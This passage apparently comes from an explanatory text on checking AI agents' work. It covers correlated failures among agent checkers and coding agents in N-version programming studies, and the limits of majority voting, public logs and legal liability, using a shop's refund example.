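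Using several independent parties reduces dependence on any one of them. If two checkers each miss 5% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 0.25%. In practice, mistakes are often related. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same small model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where either failed. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the link between their failures, but choosing that model from a different company had no further detectable effect.

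In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used coding agents to repeat a well-known 1986 experiment in which people independently wrote programs from one specification. After an initial screening, 48 programs remained. On a million random inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and they made it in different programming languages.

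When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131 per million. Voting removed the effect of one program that had failed 10,469 times, but groups that shared the geometry mistake still failed up to 419 times. Three models that read the same vague discount policy could likewise agree on the wrong refund. The shop would learn more by checking a sample of refunds against a different kind of evidence, such as bank records of what the customers paid. The parties providing evidence also need separate interests, because two auditors whom the contractor pays only for a favourable result have the same reason to approve bad work.

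Public logs make it harder for a signer to withdraw a statement or to tell different people different things. They don't make the statement true, and they help only if someone reads them. Zhu and Chang's timestamp, anchored in the Bitcoin blockchain, is strong evidence that their manifest existed before the trial began, but it doesn't show whether the planned comparison was fair. A log could preserve the CI service's "tests passed" for years without anyone noticing that the tests never included a partial return.

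Legal liability gives a signer a reason to be careful, and it can compensate the shop when something goes wrong. It also makes signed records more useful, because a contractor can't easily deny a statement it signed. But the shop is compensated only after the harm, and only if it discovers the fault and the contractor can pay. A large provider's terms may also limit what it owes. The contract also has to say what the tests must cover. If the contractor promised only to run the agreed tests and report the results honestly, and it did so, it has kept its promise and the shop bears the cost of the wrong refunds.
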